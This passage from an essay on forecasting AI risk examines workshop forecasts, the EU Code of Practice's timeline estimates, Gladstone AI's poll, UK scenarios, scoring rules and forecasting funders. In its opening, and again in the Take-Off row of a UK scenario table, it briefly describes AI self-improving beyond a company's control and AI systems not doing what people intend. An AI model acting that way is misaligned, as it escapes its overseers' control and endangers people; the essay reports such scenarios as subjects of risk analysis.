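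*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the four scenarios for 2030 that the organizers started with. In the first, society decides to stop at AI not much better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In the second, a multinational body controls the only superintelligent system. In the third, competing companies hand more and more decisions to AI until the human population is falling for reasons few people understand. In the fourth, a company secretly uses AI to improve AI and loses control of it, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

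Experts then listed developments, or "indicators", that would push the world toward each scenario. For roughly twenty of the most important indicators, the organizers identified government policies and agreements between laboratories that might matter, and turned them into questions. Teams of technical and policy experts, each with at least one professional forecaster, estimated how likely a policy was if a given development occurred, and how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy.

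One policy would have restricted access to language models so that they could not call on themselves to improve the software built around them. Participants gave the policy a 7% chance of being adopted by 2027. They thought such self-improvement had a 90% chance of happening without the policy and a 67% chance with it, which implies an 88% chance overall. If a campaign raised the policy's chance of adoption to 50%, the overall chance of self-improvement would fall to about 79%, but only if the policy itself causes the whole difference between 90% and 67%. Conditional forecasts cannot show whether it does.

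The workshop had around 20 participants, and only five or six answered each question on average. With six answers, the median is the midpoint between two people's forecasts. Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information or more thought could easily change them.

The workshop's median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 2%. Three years later, LEAP's much larger panel gave 0.3% for the same date. The workshop also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, but its definition was broad enough to include any disaster that led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern.

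Metaculus participants expected a moderate catastrophe to change politics. They estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 there would be limits on the computing power used to train AI if such a catastrophe came first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They estimated a 15% chance that by 2026 companies would be required to report large training runs. President Biden ordered companies to do this in October 2023, less than six months after Metaculus published the forecasts, although no such catastrophe had occurred.

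## How have governments used these estimates?

Governments have done more to collect estimates of AI risk than to act on them in public. The strongest evidence of use is a rule that calls for forecasts from companies, followed by a contract that paid for a report containing forecasts. Official documents that draw on experts' judgment come next, then the platforms that officials run for themselves. The weakest evidence comes from forecasters who say they have advised governments but cannot give details. Even the rule and the contract do not show whether any estimate changed a decision.

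### A European rule that asks for dates

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. One way to meet these duties is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign must write a safety framework that sorts each systemic risk into tiers. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must include "estimates of timelines" for when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has already reached.

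The Code lets a company estimate when its models will reach a higher tier by giving either a date range or probabilities. For example, a company whose best model is at the second of three tiers for cyberattacks could write "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028" for the third tier, or give a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates" that it produces with other companies.

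The date matters because protective measures take time to build. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has a cyber tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. A company might need a year to put this security in place, and might see a 10% chance of reaching the tier within one year and a 50% chance within two. If it starts the work now, there is a 10% chance that the model arrives before the security is ready. If it waits a year to start, that chance rises to 50%. A regulator who saw only the estimate "about two years" would not know how much waiting raises the risk.

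These are forecasts of what models will be able to do, so anyone who wants to estimate the probability of harm still needs a risk model like SaferAI's. There is also no independent party to decide whether the forecasts came true. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reserves its top cyber tier for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached one because it could not rule that out. A forecast of when OpenAI will reach the top tier is therefore partly a forecast of what OpenAI will decide.

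That document is the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code. It describes the tiers but doesn't estimate when they will be reached. Companies submit their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Confidentiality rules protect these submissions, so any estimated dates may appear only in documents the public cannot read.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission promises signatories streamlined compliance and says it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and three weeks later it sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signatories that have made no estimate are now accountable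 to the AI Office.

### Should companies pool their forecasts?

In March 2026 the taskforce of signatories and the AI Office discussed having companies pool their forecasts twice a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave a presentation at the meeting. Each company knows its own training plans but has to guess at everyone else's. With a pooled estimate, the companies and the regulator could see how soon the industry as a whole expects to reach a given level, and each company could see whether its own date was far from the rest.

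The taskforce met again on July 17. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarized the meeting in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The safety topics in the summary are the monitoring of models after release and the "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks. It does not mention pooled forecasts, which the Code still allows but does not require.

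There are two practical obstacles to pooling the companies' dates. Each company writes its own tiers, so "tier three" at one company may be a different event from "tier three" at another, and a median of the two dates would describe neither event. The companies would first have to agree on a shared question, perhaps one like METR's eight-hour hacking test. The group is also small. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. If five of them pooled their dates, each could subtract its own answer and learn a good deal about the other four.

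That could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets. The marginal-risk clauses apply when a company considers pushing ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A forecast that rivals were about to reach a dangerous tier might make the circumstances look exceptional.

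The chairs worried instead that the AI Office might not have enough staff to use information about the future. Its people were able but few, and constantly working to urgent deadlines, so monitoring frontier AI and considering its implications for the Office was "nobody's job". The chairs asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on the most advanced AI. There has been some movement since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a stocktaking by the AI Office of AI capabilities, incidents, and the automation of AI research in its account of a November 16 meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum. However, a stocktaking mostly covers what has already happened, so it provides little of the foresight the chairs wanted.

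### The State Department's informal poll

The US State Department paid Gladstone AI about $250,000 for its report on advanced AI and national security. The report's executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organizations and the leading AI laboratories. It recommends export controls, a new agency to license AI development, and criminal and civil liability for damage that AI causes. A notice on the first page states that its views do not represent those of the State Department or the US government.

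The Gladstone team also asked staff at the leading laboratories how likely it was that AI would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The team warned that these estimates were informal and probably subject to a lot of bias.

The warning is fair because a range depends only on the two most extreme answers. It widens as researchers ask more people, and it does not show whether most answers were near 4% or near 20%. The sample also probably included too many worried people. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their own organizations would avoid catastrophe. People who bring their fears to an interviewer are a poor guide to their colleagues' views, although they may still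 be right.

The event is not clearly defined. An AI-caused pandemic would count as global and irreversible, but so might the release of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies. Someone thinking of mass death could therefore estimate 4% and be far more alarmed than someone who reasonably estimated 20% with a release of weights in mind.

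The press treated the report as more official and more expert than it was. TIME wrote that the report's authors had spoken with more than 200 "experts", but the executive summary calls them "stakeholders", and many were government staff. Another TIME headline attributed an "extinction-level" threat to a "government-commissioned report", which is accurate but easy to mistake for the government's own opinion. TIME's article about laboratory staff reported their anonymous complaints about safety and security but not the percentages. CNN reported both the 4% to 20% range and the authors' warning.

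The plan's executive summary contains no probability of catastrophe, and argues for intervention because the worst outcomes are so severe, uncertain and hard to reverse. Its main yardstick is time. An example regime in the plan aims to ensure that anyone starting from scratch would need at least 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. The summary also recommends that officials develop warning signs and scenario-based contingency plans, neither of which requires agreement on the odds of catastrophe.

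The year 2024 ended without any event that most people would call a global and irreversible effect of AI. The probability of that outcome was 96% under a 4% forecast and 80% under a 20% forecast. An official who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be correct should therefore still have given the 20% figure a 45% chance of being the better one (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.96)). Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, compared the reasoning of people who take comfort from such years to Russian roulette: "we pulled the trigger, and hey, we're fine". He is right that one quiet year is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. It is still slight evidence against the highest estimates, and several quiet years would be stronger evidence.

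### Scenarios without odds

The British government, by contrast, has published a long official study of AI's future that gives no probabilities. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, released *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It worked with the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, and the department responsible for technology. The study describes five versions of 2030 and treats estimating how likely each one is as outside its scope.

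| Scenario | AI compared with humans by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of mental tasks | Few people adopt it, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of mental tasks | Adoption is wide, and security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, new jobs appear, and humans stay involved in most work |
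| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | AI displaces many workers, and most profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Growth is large, companies race, and AI systems that do not do what people intend pose severe risks |

The method explains part of the refusal. For the first version, in 2023, the office drew on more than 70 experts and picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Nobody voted on which were most likely. The 2026 version has six factors, because the office separated the effect on jobs from the spread of AI, and it scores each on a five-point scale.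 That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, so any one of the five scenarios is very unlikely to happen exactly as described.

The scenarios are also poorly suited to forecasting. The office does not treat them as mutually exclusive, and expects the real 2030 to mix elements of several or to move from one to another. Their probabilities would therefore not need to add up to 100%, and no judge could say in 2030 which scenario had happened. All five also assume that the British government does nothing new about AI, so that departments can use them to test policies. A probability for any of them would therefore describe a future without the new policies that the document is meant to help develop.

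The office's main argument is about deep uncertainty, which it defines as a situation where "outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown". More data improves estimates of ordinary risks, but the office argues that neither data nor calculation resolves deep uncertainty, so it makes sense to look for policies that hold up in very different futures. For example, a plan to retrain office workers for new jobs might do well in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs appear, and fail in Transformation Economy, where they don't. An official can learn this without deciding which future is coming, and can then change the plan so that it does some good in both.

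Testing policies against all five scenarios helps to find their weaknesses, but it is a bad way to decide which ones to fund. Suppose an emergency measure costs £100 million, prevents £20 billion of damage in Take-Off, and is useless in the other four scenarios. It is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 0.5% chance of happening. A search for policies that do well in every scenario would reject it whatever the chance. To decide, officials need only judge whether the chance is above or below 0.5%, but the scenarios don't help them do that.

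Readers can easily assume that five scenarios given similar space on the page are equally likely, at 20% each, which nobody at the office has claimed. The office did express some likelihoods in words. Its key findings describe what AI systems "will likely" do by 2030, what is "expected" of the market, and what harms AI "could" cause. Tetlock has long criticized phrases like these. A minister who reads that AI "could" cause existential harm without government intervention cannot tell whether the office's experts had in mind one chance in three or one in ten thousand.

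A department could combine the two approaches. The LEAP panel has already estimated the chance of catastrophe separately for slow and rapid progress, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues have asked economists how likely faster progress is. The scenarios in these studies only roughly match the British government's three levels of AI ability, so officials could not apply the estimates directly to the government's scenarios. A panel could answer the same questions about the official scenarios once those had resolution criteria.

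Scenarios, like forecasts, go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The updated version cites METR's measurements, in which the longest software task that the best AI could finish about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A standing panel can give new estimates every month, while a new set of scenarios requires workshops, drafting and peer review. The office itself reports that departments across government have used the first set to test policies, but its account does not show what any department changed as a result.

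### Likelihoods in other parts of the British government

British officials do put numbers on other dangers such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each one, they describe a reasonable worst case and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks, using past data where it exists and expert judgment otherwise.

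Bands suit rough estimates because experts who disagree over whether a chance is 1.5% or 4% still put it in the same band. The LEAP panel's 0.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 would fall in the second-lowest band, and so would an estimate three times as high. But the 2023 register listed AI among its "chronic" risks, which are continuing pressures rather than single emergencies and do not get a likelihood score. Readers of the register can therefore compare the odds of a pandemic with the odds of a large cyberattack, but cannot compare either with AI.

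British civil servants also make their own forecasts. In 2020 the Cabinet Office launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform where officials put probabilities on questions about world events and compete for accuracy. It had about 1,300 forecasters within a year. Officials who post forecasts there get a record of how good their own judgment is, which no outside report can give them. Because the public cannot see the forecasts, the platform is evidence that the British government takes probability forecasting seriously, but not that it has used any particular estimate of AI risk.

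### Rankings at the OECD

International bodies have relied more on rankings and scenarios than on probability estimates. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, has an Expert Group on AI Futures. According to an OECD (2025) meeting summary, the group identified, analysed and prioritised more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs in its first year. Its scenarios became a key input to an OECD Global Strategy Group meeting on the future of AI governance.

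This is a documented and fairly direct route from expert judgment to officials. Officials received a ranking of risks and a set of stories. A ranking can hide a disagreement that probabilities would expose, because one expert may rank a risk highly for its likelihood and another for its severity. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. The third risk could be slightly worse than the fourth or a hundred times worse.

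The same meeting included a presentation on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an evidence review that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Later editions are called the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the review, and the Government Office for Science cites 2026 work by him and his colleagues on what AI systems can already do, such as pass professional exams in law and medicine. Officials can use evidence about present abilities with far less argument than any figure for 2050, and they did so in this study.

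### Advice that stays confidential

The Forecasting Research Institute says it has advised senior American security officials and agencies in Britain and the United States, but that the details are confidential. There is no particular reason to doubt this, since security officials rarely name their advisers, the institute runs the best-known expert panel on AI, and its appearance before the European taskforce shows that regulators want to hear from it. Someone from a British government research agency also helped with its research by briefing the skeptics during the adversarial collaboration on extinction.

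But the statement covers only the first of several steps. After an institute briefs officials, they may ignore the briefing, find an estimate interesting but decide on other grounds, or quote it to support a choice they had already made. "Advised" could describe any of these cases, or a single conversation about how to word questions that involved no risk estimate.

Better evidence would come from governments, such as a contract in the public spending records, a published assessment that cites the number, or an official's explanation to a legislature of how the forecast affected a decision. Gladstone's report had a public contract and a named client, yet there is still no sign that the State Department acted on the 4% to 20% estimate. A confidential briefing is weaker evidence than that until someone who received it describes what happened next. For now, the institute has had access to governments,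 but its influence on them is unknown.

### Making insurers set a price

Governments could also leave the estimating to insurers, which lose money when they get it wrong. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, and others have proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to estimate the odds of a disaster to set a premium, and a regulator could infer those odds from the premium.

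If the law required $1 billion of cover and an insurer thought a developer had a 2% chance each year of causing at least that much damage, the premium would have to be at least $20 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. A developer that persuaded the insurer it had halved the risk would save about $10 million a year. The insurer has a reason to inspect the developer's safety measures itself, which a forecaster on a panel cannot do. Because policies renew every year, an insurer doesn't have to lock money away until 2050, as a trader would in a long-term prediction market.

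Yearly renewal does not solve the problem of rare events. If the real chance of a disaster is 1% a year and an insurer charges as if it were 0.1%, the insurer will still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, its lower prices will make it look shrewd and draw customers from rivals that priced the risk correctly. Insurers also have no loss records for AI disasters, so their first prices would rest on the same kinds of expert judgment that governments can already read for free.

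The premium also doesn't reflect damage above the policy's limit. A $1 billion policy costs the same whether the disaster would do $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, because the insurer pays $1 billion in both cases. Raising the limit helps only up to the point where the insurer would go bankrupt, and no insurer could pay for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Compulsory insurance could therefore produce a useful price for accidents at the smaller end of the LEAP panel's "major harm event", but that price would be almost no guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

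## Who pays the forecasters, and what are they rewarded for?

The people who estimate AI risk for governments seldom lose money when they are wrong, whereas an insurer that underprices a disaster eventually has to pay for it. Forecasters respond to how organizers score and pay them, the organizations that employ them depend on clients and donors, and experts bring with them the interests of their employers and causes.

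### Rewards for very unlikely events

The Brier score rewards honest answers but barely punishes mistakes about unlikely events. Suppose the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were right to put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Someone who gave the superforecasters' figure of about 0.4% should then expect a score only 0.0007 worse than someone who said 3%. Giving a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads, instead of 50%, worsens the expected score by 0.01. If a sponsor fined forecasters $1,000 times their score, the coin error would cost $10 on average and the extinction error 68 cents.

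Prizes for coming first can make this worse. Suppose two forecasters compete on ten unrelated events, each with a true chance of 3%. One correctly says 3% every time, and the other says 0.4%. There is about a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster wins. Forecasters who mainly want the prize therefore have an incentive to shade their answers toward zero. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes contest rules that make honesty the best strategy for forecasters with fixed beliefs, but those rules can still reward misreporting if forecasters would learn from one another's answers.

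A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes the extinction error more heavily. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it climbs steeply as that probability nears zero. Saying 0.4% when the truth is 3% raises the expected penalty by 0.035, compared with 0.020 for the coin error. But anyone who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so organizers have to cap it. And 97 times out of 100, the event doesn't happen and the person who said 0.4% still scores better than someone who said 3%.

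Neither rule helps much with an event decades away, because nobody can work out the score until the date arrives. At 4% interest, a 68-cent fine in 2100 is worth less than 4 cents today. If the event is human extinction, the payment is also worthless when it happens, as it would be with a bet. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. When the firm can pay only if it survives, the employee does best to say zero whatever the true risk is.

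Forecasters who are not rewarded for accuracy have no financial reason to lie, but they also have less reason to do the research. LEAP's flat fees and the adversarial collaboration's hourly pay did not reward accuracy. LEAP also has accuracy prizes, but they cannot yet reward a forecast for 2050. The best-known estimates of catastrophic AI risk therefore come largely from people paid for their time rather than for accuracy.

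### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to reward accuracy without waiting for the outcome. The organizers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams, ask both teams the same question, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They can pay within days, even if the question is about 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if forecasters expect the other team to look hard for the right answer, their best chance of matching it is to look hard themselves.

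They acknowledge that forecasters can also match without doing any work. Suppose three people each win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They win if they all build careful models and say 500 million, but also if they all do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the work, the other two can't win with a lazy answer, because that person won't give the same one. The method therefore depends on choosing forecasters whom others trust to make an effort.

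The best evidence that rewarding forecasters for matching another team's forecasts works is a randomized trial in which 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. The researchers rewarded one group for accuracy and another for matching a team of superforecasters, and gave a third no reward for either. The group rewarded for matching was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the third. Lehmann points out that the recruits had reason to think the superforecasters were better forecasters than they were, so they would naturally treat the superforecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth. Two teams of equals might behave differently, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

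In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of superforecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were similar, and the researchers think the ranking of policies held up well in hindsight. But the scheme paid people to agree, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the agreement is weak evidence that either team was right. Lehmann also describes an experiment on unlikely events, in which Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. This is encouraging for questions about catastrophe.

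The main worry is that these schemes reward people for guessing the consensus. Lehmann gives the example of a simpler game in which two players earn money if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. In AI forecasting, the player with special knowledge might be an engineer who has seen an unreleased model.

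Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That calculation is too optimistic for AI because whoever finds the fact must also persuade enough teammates to move the median, and the team may have almost no chance of finding a company secret.

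The 2022 tournament reduced this problem by asking participants for both their own forecast and a prediction of what others would say. They could then earn the reward for predicting others without distorting their own forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

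This result is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. The less worried participants may have understood the opposing arguments better, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view happens to be close to the group's median will predict the group well without understanding anyone's arguments. The median superforecaster said 1%, which is much closer to 0.4% than to 7%.

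Forecasting platforms can also reward conformity by accident. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examined the scoring system Metaculus used at the time. A co-author ranked in the site's top 50 thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. Most people would find that dull and add their own thinking, but a forecast from a thousand users may still reflect far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

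### Clients and one large funder

A forecasting firm earns its income from clients, who choose the questions. On questions that resolve within a year, a firm like Good Judgment has a public record to protect. The answer to a question about 2070 won't be known until decades after the client decides whether to rehire the firm, so the firm has some incentive to please the client.

There is no sign that this happened in the best-documented case. Open Philanthropy had already given Good Judgment a contract in March 2020, before paying the firm $231,000 to review Carlsmith's argument. The superforecasters still put the risk at a fifth of the figure that Open Philanthropy's own analyst had calculated, and Open Philanthropy let the result be made public. It did influence the design, because the superforecasters had to work through six premises that its analyst had written. A different list might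 have led them to a different number.

The larger concern is how much of the field depends on this one client. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has published these awards to the Forecasting Research Institute:

| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research on forecasting methods, over three years from December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| Bringing together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk, March 2023 | $150,000 |
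| A prize for the report on the 2022 tournament | $75,000 |
| Analysis of accuracy in past forecasting competitions | $60,000 |
| A panel of AI experts, over two years | $1,071,000 |
| A test of how well AI models forecast | $100,000 |
| General support over three years, February 2025 | $10,080,000 |

These add up to about $17.8 million. The Open Philanthropy grant for an expert panel matches LEAP's description. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* (2023) also records the $150,000, which paid for the adversarial collaboration. Open Philanthropy and IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, both helped fund the trial of reciprocal scoring. So one philanthropic organization supported the superforecasters' review, the debate between skeptics and worried participants, the standing expert panel, and part of the research into how to reward forecasters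 and experts.

That organization believes AI may be very dangerous and spends money on reducing the danger, but the results don't fit the idea that it is buying frightening numbers. In the adversarial collaboration, the same grant paid both sides alike, and they finished at 0.12% and 20%, so the source of the money cannot explain the gap between them. The superforecasters' review and the LEAP panel also produced lower figures than many of the people most worried about AI would give.

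But a funder can affect the results without changing anyone's answer. It can decide that researchers should ask about extinction before fraud or unemployment. It can also influence who takes part, as when Open Philanthropy's staff recommended people for the worried side of the collaboration. The choice of threshold also affects the results, moving the LEAP experts' median for 2050 from 2% to 62%.

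Dependence on one funder may also discourage criticism of it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere writes a newsletter about the field. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026), he wrote that he felt "a bit more free to speak" about the funder because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. One remark doesn't show that others are withholding criticism, but that is a predictable problem when most grants come from one funder.

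### Employers, causes and reputations

Experts have personal stakes in AI risk estimates, but these stakes do not all favor the same answer. An employee of an AI company may own shares that would lose value if governments decided its products were dangerous, but that might gain value if investors took the danger as a sign that the products were very powerful. People at AI safety organizations work in a field that gets more money as concern grows, but many presumably took those jobs because they were already worried.

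In LEAP's early waves, industry staff gave much the same answers as experts in other professions, and giving more weight to people at leading AI companies barely changed the results. But the questions in those waves were mostly not about catastrophe, and grouping experts by profession does not separate a safety organization's staff from other policy researchers.

LEAP's experts mostly expected much less than the heads of AI companies were predicting. These executives have more money at stake than anyone on the panel, but they have also seen models the panel hasn't. Either could explain the gap, so an official cannot simply dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship.

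Tetlock has observed that prominent experts have little to gain from giving numbers, and this also affects who joins a panel. LEAP's modest fee is unlikely to persuade a famous professor to risk being publicly wrong. Few experts accepted, and ties to effective altruism were unusually common among those who did. Some may have joined because they already believed that forecasting AI was important. Keeping individual answers anonymous can protect reputations, but it also stops outsiders from checking which experts have a stake in the result.

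### Should philanthropists keep paying?

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund in a notice dated February 25, 2026, on its *Request for Proposals*. It had planned to award $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, but now expected to support fewer projects. The fund closed on March 30, though Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other programs, including one on advanced AI.

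That spring, a forecaster named Marcus, once ranked first on Manifold, published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimated that people and organizations connected to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, but he could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. By comparison, he wrote, animal welfare campaigners had got hens out of cages and malaria charities had saved lives. He thought that forecasting was a solution looking for a problem, and that donors kept funding it because it had become part of their culture. He also argued that forecasting is fun, which makes it easy to mistake for useful work.

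The $100 million includes money for trading platforms and software, and the Forecasting Research Institute's awards in the table come to less than a fifth of it. Marcus also objected that donors had favored platforms and tools over teams of forecasters working on important questions. The institute does pay forecasters to answer such questions, but his demand for evidence of better decisions still applies to it in full.

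Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied in the comments and noted his own interest. He agreed with many of the criticisms but said that forecasting had already informed important decisions, including some at AI companies, though he could not describe most of them because of confidentiality. He suggested judging the institute alongside think tanks and other public research, whose effects are also spread out and hard to measure. He argued that governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations are right. He also admitted he was uncertain whether the work would have enough impact in future.

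Rosenberg's best public example of a forecast that affected a decision came from the 2022 tournament, where participants predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. This helped persuade Coefficient Giving, the institute's main funder, to fund better ones. Rosenberg also said that the institute had mostly shown its confidential evidence of impact to its funders and let them assess it. The organization paying for the forecasts is therefore also the main judge of whether they are useful.

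Marcus replied that it is difficult to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. That is a fair reason to want outside evidence, though Marcus's own success as a forecaster doesn't make his verdict neutral either. Another commenter said that Rosenberg's defense would be nearly empty without its arguments about AI, and that the institute should therefore have to compete with other AI safety work for money. Rosenberg largely accepted the comparison. If the institute's future grants come from AI programs, they will come from budgets meant to reduce the risks it estimates. Open Philanthropy had already funded the adversarial collaboration in this way, and it did the same for the test of AI forecasters.

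Some commenters named decisions that forecasts had affected. One, replying to a copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the discussion site LessWrong, described using prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference venue and how many emergency supplies to keep there. Marcus found this interesting but did not change his mind. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, was confident that organizations with combined spending of more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but she expected the vast majority of these organizations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. She did not know of any randomized trial of whether forecasts change decisions, and was working on one.

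## How much of the method can an outsider check?

The Forecasting Research Institute has shown its evidence of influence mostly to its funders, so everyone else must judge its estimates from what it publishes. To check an estimate properly, a reader needs the exact wording of the question, the resolution criteria, and how many people accepted or declined the invitation. The reader also needs the individual answers, the rule for combining them, the forecasters' reasons, and who paid for the work and on what terms.

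The table applies this list to the 2022 tournament, the LEAP panel, FutureFirst (a subscription service from Good Judgment), a Polymarket contract, and Gladstone AI's report, which includes an informal poll of laboratory staff.

| What a reader needs | 2022 tournament | LEAP panel | FutureFirst | Polymarket | Gladstone AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Public | Public | For subscribers | Public | A short phrase |
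| Resolution criteria | Public | Public | For subscribers | Public | None |
| Who took part and who declined | Size of each group, dropout rates | Numbers on the lists and on the panel, by field | Size of the firm's network | Accounts without names | Unnamed staff |
| Individual answers | Public, without names | Percentiles | Private | Every trade | Lowest and highest only |
| Combining rule | Median | Usually the median | Undisclosed algorithm | Market price | None |
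| Reasons | Summaries and extracts | Summaries and extracts | For subscribers | Optional comments | Anonymous remarks |
| Who paid, and the terms | Main donor publishes its grants | Report names its donors | Subscribers, on private terms | Traders, under public rules | State Department, about $250,000 |

A client can choose to make public material that would otherwise stay private, as Open Philanthropy did with each superforecaster's answers about Carlsmith's argument.

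An outsider can learn a good deal about a prediction market from its page alone. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* is a play-money market on one of LEAP's questions. Its page gives the wording, a link to LEAP's criteria, and a price for each range of answers, including 38% for a share between 5% and 10%. It also shows that traders had exchanged only 1,753 units of play money, which is a good reason not to rely on the price, but it doesn't show why anyone traded.

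LEAP's figures on who declined are unusually detailed. Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 industry staff, of whom 57 (3.5%) took part, and 881 policy researchers, of whom 96 (11%) did. A reader who suspects that the panel includes too few people who build AI can check how many of them accepted.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The figure supported their finding that experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. But the question in their appendix asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030.

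The institute plans to settle this question by polling the panel in December 2030. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, because the outcome is what a group of people say, not a fact that anyone can look up. A forecast of the poll result is a predicted share of votes, which is not the same as a probability.

Suppose Fay is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panelists to judge it generously and call it rapid. Gus thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to. If the institute scores answers by squared error, both should answer 23% when asked what share of panelists will say "rapid", even though only Gus thinks rapid progress is possible.

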